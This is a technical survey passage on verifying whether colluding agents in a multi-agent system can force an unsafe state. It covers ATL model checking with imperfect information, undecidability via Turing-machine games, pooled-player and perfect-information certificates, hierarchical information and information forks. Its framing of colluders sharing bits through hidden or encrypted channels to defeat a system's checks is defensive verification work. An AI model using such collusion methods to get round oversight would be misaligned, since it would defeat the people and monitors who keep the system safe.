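- *The richness of the specification.* Distributed synthesis asks whether programs exist for several components that together meet a specification. *Distributed Synthesis* (2013) reports that this is undecidable even for formulas whose only temporal operators are "next" and "eventually", if the system has an information fork, in which two agents each receive information from outside that the other does not get.

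### Colluders who want to reach a state

Agents 1 and 2 in the Turing machine game behave like defenders, since they try to stay out of the error state forever. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok has the same form as ⟨⟨rest⟩⟩G safe, so the theorem applies directly to preventability. Demaine and Hearn's team computation game better illustrates unforceability, which concerns colluders who try to reach a state.

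Two colluders face a referee who sees everything. The referee's notes have a fixed size, so they fit into the state of a finite model. Each colluder must dictate M's entire computation, one symbol per round, with a marker between configurations. Each keeps two copies, A and B. In every round the referee privately tells each colluder which copy to continue. Neither colluder learns what the other dictates or which copy the other is working on.

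The referee compares the copies as follows:

1. If a copy from each colluder started the same configuration together and they have advanced together since, their symbols must agree.
2. If one copy is exactly one configuration ahead of the other, it must follow from the other by a legal step of M. A step changes the tape only near the head, so the referee needs to remember only a few symbols at a time.
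3. If a check fails, the colluders lose. If a copy completes a configuration in which M accepts, meaning that it halts with a positive answer, they win.

A colluder can never rule out that the referee is checking its current symbol, either against the other colluder's record or against the known starting configuration. Any strategy that dictates a false symbol therefore loses on some path. If both colluders dictate honestly, they pass every check, and they win if and only if the computation reaches an accepting configuration. So the colluders can force a win exactly when M accepts the blank tape, and no algorithm can decide whether that happens for every M.

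The two copies fix a gap in the 1979 argument, where each player had a single record and the referee chose who would continue. This works only if a player doesn't know how many turns the other has had. Demaine and Hearn observe that if everyone can count turns, the player whose record is behind knows it is safe from checks and can dictate nonsense. Agents with perfect recall can count rounds, so the older argument does not apply to them. With two copies each, both players dictate in every round, and counting rounds does not reveal which copies have advanced.

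### A search that finds every attack

Call a strategy of coalition A an attack if it makes ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe true, so that every path on which the coalition follows it reaches the unsafe state. By definition, different paths could take different amounts of time, perhaps with no upper limit. In fact every attack has a deadline, by the following argument:

1. Fix an attack s, and consider all histories that can occur under s and have not yet reached the unsafe state. They form a tree, in which each history branches into its possible continuations by one round.
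2. Every history has finitely many continuations, because the agents outside A have finitely many joint actions.
3. König's lemma states that an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children contains an infinite branch.
4. An infinite branch of this tree would be a path on which the coalition follows s and never reaches the unsafe state. That contradicts the assumption that s is an attack.
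5. So the tree is finite and has a longest history. If that history has lasted n rounds, every path reaches the unsafe state within n+1 rounds.

A simple procedure can therefore search for an attack. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it lists every joint uniform strategy for the first n rounds and checks whether one reaches the unsafe state on every path within those rounds. For each n there are finitely many strategies and paths. If an attack exists, the search finds it when n reaches the attack's deadline. For the gate with a channel, the search succeeds at n = 3, where E picks a bit, R sends it and O presses the matching button.

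For the gate without a channel, every plan fails at every n, so the search runs forever without establishing that the colluders cannot force the gate open.

An algorithm also cannot calculate, from the model alone, a number of rounds beyond which no first attack can appear. If one could, searching up to that number would decide the problem. The longest deadlines for first attacks therefore grow faster with the size of the model than any computable function. In practice, a search becomes infeasible long before such deadlines. Two agents with three actions each and two possible observations per round (after a fixed first one) have about 4 × 10²⁹ joint plans for five rounds.

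An attack with a deadline needs only finite memory, because the coalition's actions after the deadline don't matter. So for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe, perfect recall is equivalent to finite memory of unknown size. Knowing that real agents have finite memory therefore makes no difference unless the verifier can state a limit on that memory.

The search finds only attacks that are certain to work, so it does not report random guessing at the gate that restarts after a wrong press.

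### The missing side is the certificate

Every sound certification method, meaning one that never wrongly answers "safe", fails to certify some models where the coalition has no attack. If a sound method certified all of them, a verifier could run it alongside the search, alternating one step of each. One of the two would always halt, so together they would decide an undecidable problem. The method must miss infinitely many safe models, because if it missed only finitely many, a designer could add those to it as a list.

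The same asymmetry holds for preventability. If the defenders have no strategy that keeps the system safe, then for some n every plan fails within n rounds. Otherwise, for every n, some plan would keep the system safe for n rounds. By König's lemma, there would then be an infinite sequence of such plans, each extending the last, and together they would form a strategy that never fails. A search can therefore confirm that a state is not preventable, but no procedure can confirm every case in which it is preventable.

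A verifier can still confirm that the unsafe state is preventable in some systems. It can go through the defenders' finite-memory strategies one by one and use an ordinary graph search to check whether the unsafe state is still reachable under each. This eventually certifies every system that has a finite-memory defence. Some preventable systems must have only defences that need unbounded memory, since otherwise the search would confirm every preventable case, which no algorithm can do.

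If an unfinished search for attacks has completed round n without finding one, the coalition provably has no strategy that guarantees reaching the unsafe state within n rounds. If the designer always shuts the system down and resets it after n rounds, and agents carry nothing over, this fully certifies that the coalition cannot force the unsafe state. If the system keeps running, the coalition may still have a slower attack.

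A particular system may still be provably safe, and a designer usually has only one to certify. A short argument about what O can see settled the case of the gate without a channel. Other systems may be proved safe using a symmetry, an invariant or a bound on what the colluders can learn. But the theorem implies that under any fixed set of sound proof rules, some safe system has no proof. A computer could list all the proofs that the rules allow, so if every safe system had one, this listing would confirm every safe case, which the theorem rules out. The designer of a system without a proof would need stronger assumptions or a different design.

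### Acting only on common knowledge

*Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable*, by Diaconu and Dima, shows that model checking remains undecidable even when colluders can act only on what is common knowledge among them, if agents have perfect recall and can count rounds. One might try this restriction to remove crossing observations, a possible cause of the undecidability, because all members would then base their actions on the same information.

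In this semantics, a coalition member must choose the same action in any two histories that a common-knowledge chain connects. Members can always work out what the others have done, since they all base their choices on the same information. But whether a chain connects two histories can itself be undecidable.

The proof again simulates a Turing machine, this time encoding each configuration as a single history, one symbol per round. Other histories each encode one step of the machine. Agent 1 cannot distinguish a configuration's history from that of a step that starts there, and agent 2 cannot distinguish a step's history from that of the configuration it produces. A chain of such indistinguishable histories therefore links the initial configuration to a halting one exactly if the machine halts. The agents in this model have only one action, so the difficulty lies entirely in determining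 what is common knowledge.

This proof relies on evaluating a coalition operator in the middle of a play, because with only one action per agent, a graph search would decide any unnested formula at a known start. Giving each agent one choice removes that dependence. An outsider chooses which history to spell out and when to end it, and both agents must then answer 0 or 1. It is an error for either agent to answer 1 after the initial configuration or 0 after a halting one, and any answer is acceptable after other histories. If a deterministic machine halts, a chain connects the two configurations on a long enough tape, so the agents must answer the same way after both, and one answer is wrong. If the machine never halts, the agents can answer correctly every time. So even the unnested formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok, which is true when the agents can avoid error forever, is undecidable at a start that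 both agents recognise.

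## Treating a coalition as one player that pools its information

The undecidability proofs require at least two colluders who each see something the other does not. A verifier can avoid undecidability by analysing a stronger opponent, a single imaginary "pooled player" who sees everything that any coalition member sees and chooses all the members' actions. For every finite model, an algorithm can decide whether the pooled player can force the unsafe state. If the pooled player cannot, the real coalition cannot either, even if its members have hidden channels to each other. However, this method raises false alarms about systems that are safe only because the colluders cannot share what they see.

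### Tracking what one player considers possible

A player with perfect recall has an ever-longer history, but to plan ahead it only needs to know which states the system could be in now. These states form its knowledge set. Chatterjee and colleagues update the set after every round. If the player has knowledge set K, takes action σ and then makes observation o, its new knowledge set is

K′ = Post(K, σ) ∩ o

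Here Post(K, σ) is the set of states that can follow a state in K when the player takes action σ, and o is the set of states that produce this observation. The knowledge set initially contains only the start state.

The knowledge sets are the positions of a new game. In each round the player picks an action, and an opponent picks one of the observations that could follow. The player always knows its own knowledge set, so this is a game of perfect information. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the player can guarantee a goal in the original game exactly when it can in the new one, as long as it can observe whether the goal has been met:

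- If the player can win the new game, it can compute its knowledge set during the original game and take the action that wins from there.
- If it can win the original game, its strategy prescribes one action for each sequence of observations. A sequence of knowledge sets and actions determines what the player has observed, so the same action is available to it in the new game.

A verifier solves the new game by working backwards. It first marks every knowledge set that contains only unsafe states. It then repeatedly marks any set from which some action leads only to marked sets, until it can mark no more. The player can force an unsafe state if and only if the initial knowledge set is marked.

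In the gate without a channel, O alone can have only four of the 31 non-empty sets of states as its knowledge set:

| O's knowledge set | O's action | Possible next sets |
|---|---|---|
| {start} | none that matters | {q0, q1} |
| {q0, q1} | wait | {q0, q1} |
| {q0, q1} | press 0 or press 1 | {open} or {locked} |
| {open} | none that matters | {open} |
| {locked} | none that matters | {locked} |

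The verifier marks {open} and then stops. It cannot mark {q0, q1}, because either press may lead to {locked} and waiting changes nothing. So O cannot force the gate open.

The pooled player for R and O also has R's view, which distinguishes all five states, so each of its knowledge sets contains one state. The verifier marks {open}, then {q0} because of "press 0" and {q1} because of "press 1", and finally {start}. The pooled player can force the gate open in two rounds, which R and O cannot do without a channel.

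If O loses the game on knowledge sets, that does not prove the outsiders can keep the gate shut. In that game, the opponent waits until O has pressed to decide whether the press opens or locks the gate, whereas in the real gate E fixes the bit before O presses.

### Damage that nobody notices

Colluding agents can reach an unsafe state without being able to tell that they have. Chatterjee and colleagues exclude goals that a coalition can reach without knowing it, because their construction can give the wrong answer for such goals.

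Suppose that a wrong press has no effect, that the gate shuts again one round after it opens, and that O's screen never changes. O can then press 0 and afterwards 1, which opens the gate at some point whichever bit E picked. But O never knows at any moment that the gate is open:

| Moment | What O considers possible | Cases in which the gate has not yet opened |
|---|---|---|
| after E picks | b = 0 and shut, or b = 1 and shut | b = 0 and b = 1 |
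| after O presses 0 | b = 0 and open, or b = 1 and shut | b = 1 |
| after O presses 1 | b = 0 and shut, or b = 1 and open | none |

A verifier that looked for a knowledge set containing only open states would find none and wrongly report that O cannot force the gate open. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) solves this by also tracking the possible states whose histories have not yet reached the goal, shown in the right-hand column. The player succeeds if this second set eventually becomes empty on every branch.

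For the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe, a simpler remedy is to let the player see the unsafe state whenever it occurs. This doesn't change whether the formula holds. Until the unsafe state occurs, the player learns only that it hasn't occurred yet. A plan can assume this anyway, because nothing the player does after the unsafe state occurs affects the result.

### What the construction costs

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 knowledge sets, so solving the new game can take exponential time, which is consistent with the single-agent case being EXPTIME-complete. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues avoids building the whole game on knowledge sets. A player that can win with knowledge set K can also win with any non-empty subset of K, since it has fewer possibilities to handle. The algorithm therefore stores only the largest winning sets, but it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

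For ATL* goals, the problem stays 2EXPTIME-complete when a single player has imperfect information. Kupferman and Vardi concluded from such results that imperfect information doesn't make the problem harder. Chatterjee and colleagues reply that the added difficulty is hidden because specifications written as compact formulas already make the problem hard. With an explicit model and a simple goal such as reaching a state, the complexity rises from P under perfect information to EXPTIME under imperfect information.

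When the coalition is treated as one player, we can also check whether it could succeed by guessing. Chatterjee and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm that decides whether a player can reach a target with probability 1 by randomising its actions. The algorithm would detect the danger in the gate that restarts after a wrong press, but would miss it in the original gate, because a coin flip opens that gate only half the time.

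### A logic of coalitions that communicate

Dima, Enea and Guelev define a version of ATL in which a coalition acts on its distributed knowledge, which is what its members know when they pool their observations. A strategy for coalition A chooses an action for each member based on the sequence of their joint observations. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true if one such strategy guarantees φ from every history that the members cannot rule out from their pooled observations.

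Dima and colleagues prove that model checking is decidable for this logic, under these conditions:

- The model is finite, and each agent observes a fixed set of atomic propositions. States that agree on all of them look the same to it.
- Agents have perfect recall and can count rounds.
- Formulas belong to ATL, with an added operator for distributed knowledge. The paper states only a belief that the method extends to ATL*.
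- Every coalition in the formula pools its observations. The goal itself need not be observable to any member.

The algorithm starts with the innermost coalition operator. It splits each state into copies, one for each knowledge set the coalition might have there, and labels the copies where the formula holds. It then treats the label as an ordinary proposition and moves outwards. An unnested safety formula needs only one split, but each additional nested operator can require another, so the computation required can grow by an exponential with every level of nesting.

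An example in the paper shows the difference pooling makes. Alice and Bob work for the same company, which gives each of them a short or a long task, but never gives them both a long one. After work, one must do the shopping and the other must collect their child from the nursery. The shop closes early, so anyone with a long task cannot do the shopping. If Alice and Bob pool what they know, they can always get both errands done.

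They cannot do this without communicating. If Alice has the short task, she must go shopping, because Bob may have the long one. Bob must do the same if he has the short task. When both have short tasks, both go shopping and nobody collects the child.

In *Model-checking strategic ability and knowledge of the past of communicating coalitions*, Guelev and Dima attribute the decidability of an earlier version of the logic to the same requirement, that strategies depend on distributed knowledge.

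Researchers disagree about whether pooling exaggerates what a coalition can do or describes it correctly. Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015), in *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*, hold that it is correct. In their version of the shell game, only one guesser sees where the ball goes, and only the other can choose a shell. R and O divide the work in the same way. Under the existing semantics the two guessers cannot win together. The paper finds this counterintuitive, because people who form a coalition usually share what they know. Under its own definition, the guessers win.

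In *Multi-agency Is Coordination and (Limited) Communication*, Ågotnes, Jamroga and Kaźmierczak (2014) argue that limited coordination distinguishes several agents from one. A team that fully coordinates its actions and its information may as well count as a single agent.

Whether a pooled player is the right model for certification depends on the system. It may describe colluders accurately if they can communicate in ways the model omits, but it may be too strong if the model already includes every channel. Hawke notes in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* that ATL itself apparently relies on perfectly reliable communication between cooperating agents to avoid the problem of how they coordinate. Members of a standard coalition need this communication only to settle on a plan before play begins, while members of a pooled coalition need it in every round.

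### Why the certificate covers hidden channels

Every joint strategy of separate members is also available to the pooled player:

1. Suppose the members of A have uniform strategies that together force the unsafe state.
2. After each history h, let the pooled player choose the actions that the members would choose after h.
3. If the pooled player cannot distinguish h from another history h′, no member can, because the pooled player sees at least as much as each of them. So every member chooses the same action after h and h′, and the pooled player does too. Its strategy is therefore uniform.
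4. The pooled player's strategy allows exactly the same paths as the members' strategies, so it also forces the unsafe state.

*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2018) uses the third step for individual agents. If an agent can follow a strategy with a coarse view of the system, it can still follow that strategy when its view becomes finer.

So if the pooled player cannot force the unsafe state from the start, the members cannot either. The verifier should evaluate the formula at a starting state that the pooled player can distinguish from all others. Otherwise, the logic of Dima and colleagues also requires the strategy to work from the states that the player cannot distinguish from the start, and a dangerous coalition might pass the check.

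Suppose the members also have a channel that the model omits. Each member's action may then depend on the messages it receives as well as its own observations. But the messages depend only on what their senders have observed or received, so every action still depends only on what the members have jointly observed, and the pooled player could have chosen the same actions. This holds even if the messages are delayed, encrypted or hidden in harmless-looking text. One check therefore covers every possible channel among the members and every smaller coalition.

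A gate with three secret bits illustrates this. R sees b, O sees c, and neither sees d. The right button is button 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and button 0 otherwise. After E deals the bits, the pooled player knows b and c but not d, so two states remain possible, and they require different buttons. The pooled player cannot force the gate open, so R and O cannot either, however much they tell each other.

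Treating the coalition as one player that pools its information gives a decidable and sound test for any finite model, including those in classes where the exact question is undecidable. In effect, the designer has to show that the coalition as a whole lacks some information or action it needs to reach an unsafe state.

### A cheaper check with perfect information

A verifier can overestimate the coalition further by letting it see the entire state. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* uses this as an upper bound, because a coalition that cannot force an outcome with perfect information cannot force it with a limited view. The paper describes the bound as what the coalition might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". It considers memoryless strategies, but the argument also holds for perfect recall, because extra memory does not help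 a coalition reach a state if it already sees everything.

The backward search now marks individual states instead of sets of states. It starts by marking the unsafe states, then marks any state where the coalition has a joint action that leads to a marked state whatever the others do. This takes time proportional to the number of transitions. In the paper's experiments on a voting model with 50,625 states, computing the upper bound took less than a second for each of two formulas, after about 14 seconds to build the model. For one of the formulas, the exact method already timed out at 3,375 states.

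*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) combines this upper bound with a lower bound. The result is guaranteed correct if the two bounds agree and is inconclusive otherwise. The bounds always agreed in the paper's experiments. A negative answer from the upper bound is enough to certify that a coalition cannot force an unsafe state.

The two checks compare as follows on versions of the gate:

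| Colluders and gate | Can they force it open? | Pooled check | Perfect-information check |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and R, no channel | no | certified | certified |
| O alone, no channel | no | certified | inconclusive |
| R and O, three secret bits | no | certified | inconclusive |
| R and O, one secret bit, no channel | no | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| R and O, one secret bit, with a channel | yes | inconclusive | inconclusive |

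If the unsafe state is reachable, a verifier can first run the perfect-information check, which takes less computation, and then try the pooled check if the first is inconclusive.

In the gate without a channel, R and O cannot force the gate open, but neither check can certify this. Any sound method must fail to certify some safe systems, and pooling misses those that are safe only because the agents can't combine what they know. For example, if a designer splits a password between two agents so that neither can use it alone, the pooled player has the whole password.

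An inconclusive result is still useful because it comes with a winning strategy for the pooled player. For R and O, that strategy uses b, which only R sees, to choose a button, which only O can press. The designer therefore knows to check whether R could tell O the bit. If R might be able to, the designer can hide b from R as well, and the pooled check will certify the gate. If R can't, the designer needs a method that accounts for the agents being separate.

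### Where the argument fails

Overestimating a coalition's abilities is safe only when its members are the ones trying to cause harm. Suppose instead that R and O are defenders, and a disaster follows unless O presses the matching button in the round after E picks the bit. The pooled player can prevent the disaster, but R and O cannot without a channel. A pooled check of ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩G safe would therefore wrongly return true.

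The same problem arises in formulas that mention both colluders and defenders. For example, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩G safe means that coalition A cannot force a state in which the defenders D are no longer able to keep the system safe. If the verifier overestimates D, it may miss states in which the real defenders cannot keep the system safe. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* handles this by switching between upper and lower bounds at every negation, which also requires underestimates, for example from limiting the defenders' memory.

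Belardinelli and colleagues study terrorist fraud, an attack on identity schemes in which an insider helps an attacker pass an identity check once, but in such a way that the attacker cannot pass later without help. The formula for the attack therefore includes the condition that the attacker is unable to pass later checks alone. If a verifier gave the attacker perfect information, the attacker could see the secret key and pass every later check alone. The formula would then be false, and the verifier would report that no such fraud is possible.

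Nesting can cause errors even when the formula mentions only colluders, because real agents remember what they tell each other. Dima and colleagues instead assume a virtual supervisor that collects the members' observations and sends back only instructions, so no member learns what the others saw. For example, for the gate without a modelled channel, the formula ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F (shut ∧ ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F open) means that R and O can reach a point where the gate is still shut but O could open it alone. If R can secretly tell O the bit, this is true in reality but false in the logic of Dima and colleagues, because there O never learns the bit. The perfect-information check raises an alarm in this case.

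The pooled certificate also assumes that members learn nothing from outsiders beyond what the model includes. In the gate with three secret bits, R and O can open the gate if E tells either of them d. The verifier can account for this leak by adding d to what one of them observes. A separate decidability result covers systems where any message from an outsider to one member reaches every member, and it does not require members to pool everything they see.

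The perfect-information check covers leaks of any fact already recorded in the state, but not leaks about what an outsider is about to do. In the matching game of Alur and colleagues, player 1 cannot force a match even with perfect information, but it can match every time if player 2 announces its move beforehand. An outsider that reveals its plans to the coalition, or adapts them to help it, therefore has to count as a member.

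## Coalitions in which some members see more than others

The pooled check cannot certify the gate without a channel, because it lets O act on a bit, b, that only R sees. If the verifier can rank the colluders so that each sees at least as much as those below, an algorithm can keep their views separate and still give the right answer in every case. R ranks above O because R sees b as well as everything O sees.

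The ranking rules out the ever-longer chain of histories that the undecidability proof uses as the Turing machine's tape. If R ranks above O, any two histories that R cannot tell apart also look the same to O, so all the histories in a chain look the same to O, however long the chain is. The coalition's common knowledge is therefore exactly what its lowest-ranked member knows, and its distributed knowledge is what its highest-ranked member knows.

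### Removing one colluder at a time

A strategy for O forms a tree that branches wherever O may receive different observations, and each node carries O's next action. R's tree has more branches because R observes more. There are infinitely many such trees, but a finite automaton can read a tree and accept or reject it.

Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, use automata of this kind to construct programs for distributed systems, building on earlier work by Pnueli and Rosner and by Kupferman and Vardi. Applied to a coalition that wants to reach an unsafe state, the method has four steps:

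1. Build an automaton that reads a joint plan for all members and accepts it if every path reaches the unsafe state.
2. Remove the best-informed member. The new automaton reads only the other members' plan and guesses the removed member's actions. It accepts a plan exactly when the removed member has some strategy that makes it succeed.
3. Repeat this for the next member down, until only the lowest one remains.
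4. Check whether the last automaton accepts any tree at all. A finite search settles this. If it accepts none, the coalition cannot force the unsafe state.

In the gate without a channel, removing R leaves an automaton that reads O's plan. Until O presses, this plan has a single branch, because q0 and q1 look the same to O. The automaton sends one copy for q0 and another for q1 along this branch, and both must reach the open gate. The copy for q1 ends in the locked state if O presses 0, the copy for q0 does if O presses 1, and neither reaches the open gate if O never presses. The automaton therefore accepts no plan, so R and O cannot force the gate open, which the pooled check could not establish.

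With the channel, the automaton can guess that R sends 0 at q0 and 1 at q1. O's tree now branches on the message, and the automaton accepts the plan "press the number you received".

The method has to start with the best-informed member. The automaton works on each branch of O's tree separately, so it cannot make its guesses on different branches agree. If R sees everything O sees, those guesses need not agree, because R can tell the branches apart. But in the variant where O holds a private bit c, O's tree branches on c. R cannot see c, so R must act the same way on both branches, and the automaton cannot enforce that.

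If a ranked coalition has a winning strategy, the method also constructs one that needs only finite memory. This helps with preventability, because whenever ranked defenders have a defence, the method produces one that the designer can install as a program.

Removing agents one at a time also helps when a team tries to maximise its expected reward. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) studies such teams when each member sees only part of the situation. Solving for all members' decisions together makes each planning step doubly exponential. When information is ranked, the method can settle one member's decisions at a time and still find the optimal plan, which greatly reduces the time needed.

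### What each rank costs

Before guessing a member's actions, the algorithm must rebuild the automaton so that only one copy visits each node of that member's tree. Otherwise, two copies at the same node could guess different actions, although the member can take only one. The rebuilt automaton can be exponentially larger, and each further rank can require another rebuild.

The number of possible descriptions of what the members know grows rapidly with each lower-ranked agent. In the basic gate, a single agent has at most 31 possible knowledge sets. An agent ranked below it may be unsure which of these sets the first agent has, so a complete description of both agents' uncertainty is a set of knowledge sets, and there are about 2.1 billion of those. For a third agent below them, the corresponding number has about 646 million digits. Few of these combinations occur in so small a model, but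 *Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, by Peterson, Reif and Azhar, proves that in the worst case each additional group of players with the same information adds another exponential to the computation required.

Model checking on ranked models is therefore non-elementary. The height of the tower of exponentials depends on the number of distinct views in the coalition, not on the number of members. Checking only pairs of agents is doubly exponential in the number of states. This is still prohibitive for large models, but it does not get worse as more agents join the system.

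Researchers continue to find uses for this class despite the computation it requires. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) verifies properties that compare several runs of a system, such as whether its public output leaks a secret. It turns the question into a game in which each player controls one run and sees only the runs that come before it in the formula. This ranks the players by how much they see, so an algorithm can solve the game. A winning strategy proves the property, but some properties hold even when no winning strategy exists. *Prophecies all the Way* (Winter and Zimmermann, 2025) closes this gap by making the opponent commit to certain facts about its future moves.

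### Rankings that depend on memory or change during play

The gate compares what R and O can see in a single state. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, extend the idea to what agents can infer from everything they have observed. They use an agent's information set, which contains all histories that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. A smaller information set means more knowledge. The four classes, from narrowest to widest, are:

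- *Hierarchical observation.* One fixed ranking holds in every state: if a higher-ranked agent cannot tell two states apart, neither can a lower-ranked one.
- *Static hierarchical information.* One fixed ranking holds after every history: the information set of a higher-ranked agent lies inside that of a lower-ranked one.
- *Dynamic hierarchical information.* The agents have a ranking after every history, but it may differ from one history to another.
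- *Recurring hierarchical information.* The ranking may lapse, but on every infinite play it returns infinitely often.

The basic gate has hierarchical observation. Suppose instead that R sees b for one round only, after which R's screen goes blank and b appears on O's screen. Neither agent sees everything the other sees, because each sees b at a time when the other does not. But R remembers b, so it always knows at least as much as O, and the ranking by knowledge is static. If O then receives a new secret that R cannot see, O knows more than R and the ranking becomes dynamic.

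As an example of a recurring ranking, suppose the two-bit gate runs in cycles of ten rounds. At the start of each cycle, E gives b to R and c to O, so each agent knows a bit the other doesn't. At the end of the cycle, both agents see both bits, and their information is equal again. The game keeps producing new differences in what the agents know, as the undecidability proof requires, but it also keeps removing them.

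The original two-bit gate belongs to none of the four classes. After the deal, R's information set in q00 contains the histories leading to q00 and q01, while O's contains those leading to q00 and q10. Neither set contains the other, and this stays true while O waits. Adding the channel doesn't bring the gate into any of the classes, because R may stay silent forever.

Berwanger and colleagues show which goals an algorithm can handle in each class, and how hard it is to tell whether a model belongs to it:

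| Class | Testing whether a model belongs | Goals for which the game is decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical observation | polynomial time | all ω-regular goals |
| Static hierarchical information | polynomial time | all ω-regular goals |
| Dynamic hierarchical information | polynomial time | all ω-regular goals |
| Recurring hierarchical information | PSPACE-complete | ω-regular goals that every player can observe |

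A goal is ω-regular if a finite automaton reading infinite runs can check it. Every goal that ATL* can state with temporal operators alone is ω-regular. Berwanger and colleagues conjecture that the result for recurring rankings also holds for goals that players cannot observe.

The proof for dynamic rankings replaces the real agents with "shadow players". The first always has the view and actions of whichever agent currently knows most, the second has those of the agent that knows next most, and so on. The shadow players' ranking is fixed, so the earlier method applies to them. To translate the result back, each real agent needs to know which shadow player it currently corresponds to. It can work this out because an agent that knows everything another agent knows can also tell that it does.

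In a model with n agents and m states, a recurring ranking lapses for at most 2^(c·n²m²) rounds at a time, where c is a constant. Lapses can be very long even in small models. Berwanger and colleagues describe a game in which Nature secretly chooses one of several loops whose lengths are prime numbers. With loops of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states (41 in total), two players who stay on the loops have comparable information only once every 30,030 rounds.

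### From games to formulas

Berthon and colleagues extend these results to ATL*. Their transfer theorem applies to classes of models where a model stays in the class when any reachable state becomes its starting state. If an algorithm can solve every coalition's games for all ω-regular goals on such a class, then model checking ATL* with imperfect information and perfect recall is decidable on that class. The first three kinds of ranking meet both conditions.

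The algorithm works from the inside of the formula outwards:

1. Choose an innermost subformula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, one with no coalition operator inside φ.
2. For each reachable state, solve the game in which A tries to achieve φ from that state.
3. Label the states where A wins with a new proposition, and replace the subformula with it.
4. Repeat until no coalition operators remain, then evaluate what is left at the start.

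Step 2 begins with what Berthon and colleagues call abstraction, which removes every agent outside A and assigns their actions to Nature, a player whose choices aren't restricted by a view. The paper's theorems require a ranking of all agents because an ATL* formula may mention any coalition. But a formula with a single coalition operator, such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe, leads only to games played by A, and abstraction has already removed the other agents' views, so only the members of A need to be ranked. Users, monitors and other bystanders may have any mixture of private information without affecting decidability or adding ranks that increase the computational complexity.

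A verifier that checks many coalitions can use a different ranking for each. Every subset of a ranked coalition is also ranked, so if the largest possible coalition has a ranking, one exact check covers all the coalitions inside it. If the largest coalition has no ranking, some smaller ones may still have one.

The standard semantics handles nested formulas poorly because it starts the inner game afresh. In the gate without a channel, the formula ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F (shut ∧ ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F open) is true. The algorithm solves O's game from q0 separately and finds that "press 0" wins, although O cannot know that play has reached q0. This only raises a false alarm if the inner coalition consists of colluders, but it can hide a danger if the coalition consists of defenders.

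Goals about knowledge are harder to handle. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that such goals are still decidable for ranked agents who do not know each other's strategies, under suitable restrictions on the formula, but that constructing strategies for these goals is undecidable if the agents do know each other's strategies, even when they are ranked. Colluders who plan together fall into the second case, since each can draw conclusions from knowing what the others plan to do. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe avoids this problem because it does not mention knowledge.

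### Recurring rankings and the safety formula

Berthon and colleagues do not extend their theorem to recurring rankings. The underlying result requires goals that every player can observe, and the labels the algorithm adds in step 3 are generally not observable. They remark that one could still handle formulas without nested coalitions if agents can observe all the propositions, but they leave this out because it "does not seem of much interest".

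This result matters for certification because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe has no nested coalitions. Its only proposition is "unsafe", and after abstraction the only remaining players are the members of A. So the result applies directly if every member of A can see whether the current state is unsafe.

Often some member cannot see this. The two-bit gate with ten-round cycles would be an example if O's screen did not show whether the gate was open. The verifier can then add an alarm to the model that every colluder can see and that goes off when the unsafe state first occurs. As with the pooled player, this does not affect whether the formula holds, because each member can act throughout as if the alarm were silent.

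The alarm also preserves the ranking. It rules out the same histories for every member, so if one member's information set lay inside another's, it still does. So ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe is decidable for every coalition with a recurring ranking, whether or not its members can recognise the unsafe state. Berwanger and colleagues note in passing that, for reachability and safety, it makes no substantial difference whether a goal is observable. The same argument works for defenders who must keep the system safe, because they have already lost when the alarm sounds.

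It fails for goals that no finite part of a play can settle, such as causing a breach infinitely often. An alarm would then give the colluders information they could still use. For such goals, the conjecture of Berwanger and colleagues would have to be true.

### Information forks

The same decidability boundary appears in a different form in distributed synthesis, where a diagram shows which processes send data to which. Finkbeiner and Schewe prove that an algorithm can solve the synthesis problem for every specification exactly when the diagram contains no information fork. Two processes form a fork only if neither can fully deduce what the other receives from outside.

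The test compares the processes in pairs. To check whether process p knows at least as much as process p′, it ignores every connection whose contents p sees completely. If information from the environment can no longer reach p′ along the remaining connections, p knows at least as much as p′. If neither process knows at least as much as the other, they form a fork. For n processes and v variables, the test takes at most time proportional to n²v.

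A fork can disappear when the designer fixes the program of one process. Finkbeiner and Schewe give the example of five processes in a ring, where neighbours can communicate in both directions. Two of the processes form a fork, which disappears when the program of one of them is fixed. In a collusion check, an agent with a fixed program is part of the model rather than the coalition, so the ranking does not have to include it.

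Letting the two processes read each other's output does not remove a fork. The environment can give each process a private key, and the specification can refer to the decrypted content of their messages. Each process then sees all the other's messages but gains no information from them. Whether the fork remains depends on whether one process also receives the other's inputs.

A fork in the diagram makes synthesis undecidable for some specifications, but it may still be decidable for others. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) covers two processes and specifications that can describe the link between them but not the contents of their messages. The fork criterion does not apply there, and synthesis is decidable. A collusion check can rarely use this result, since whether a state is unsafe often depends on what the agents have told each other. For specifications written in ATL itself,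 Berthon and colleagues report that the absence of forks is no longer enough for decidability. Schewe and Finkbeiner, in *Distributed Synthesis for Alternating-Time Logics*, give an algorithm for such specifications when, of any two processes, one sees all the other's inputs.

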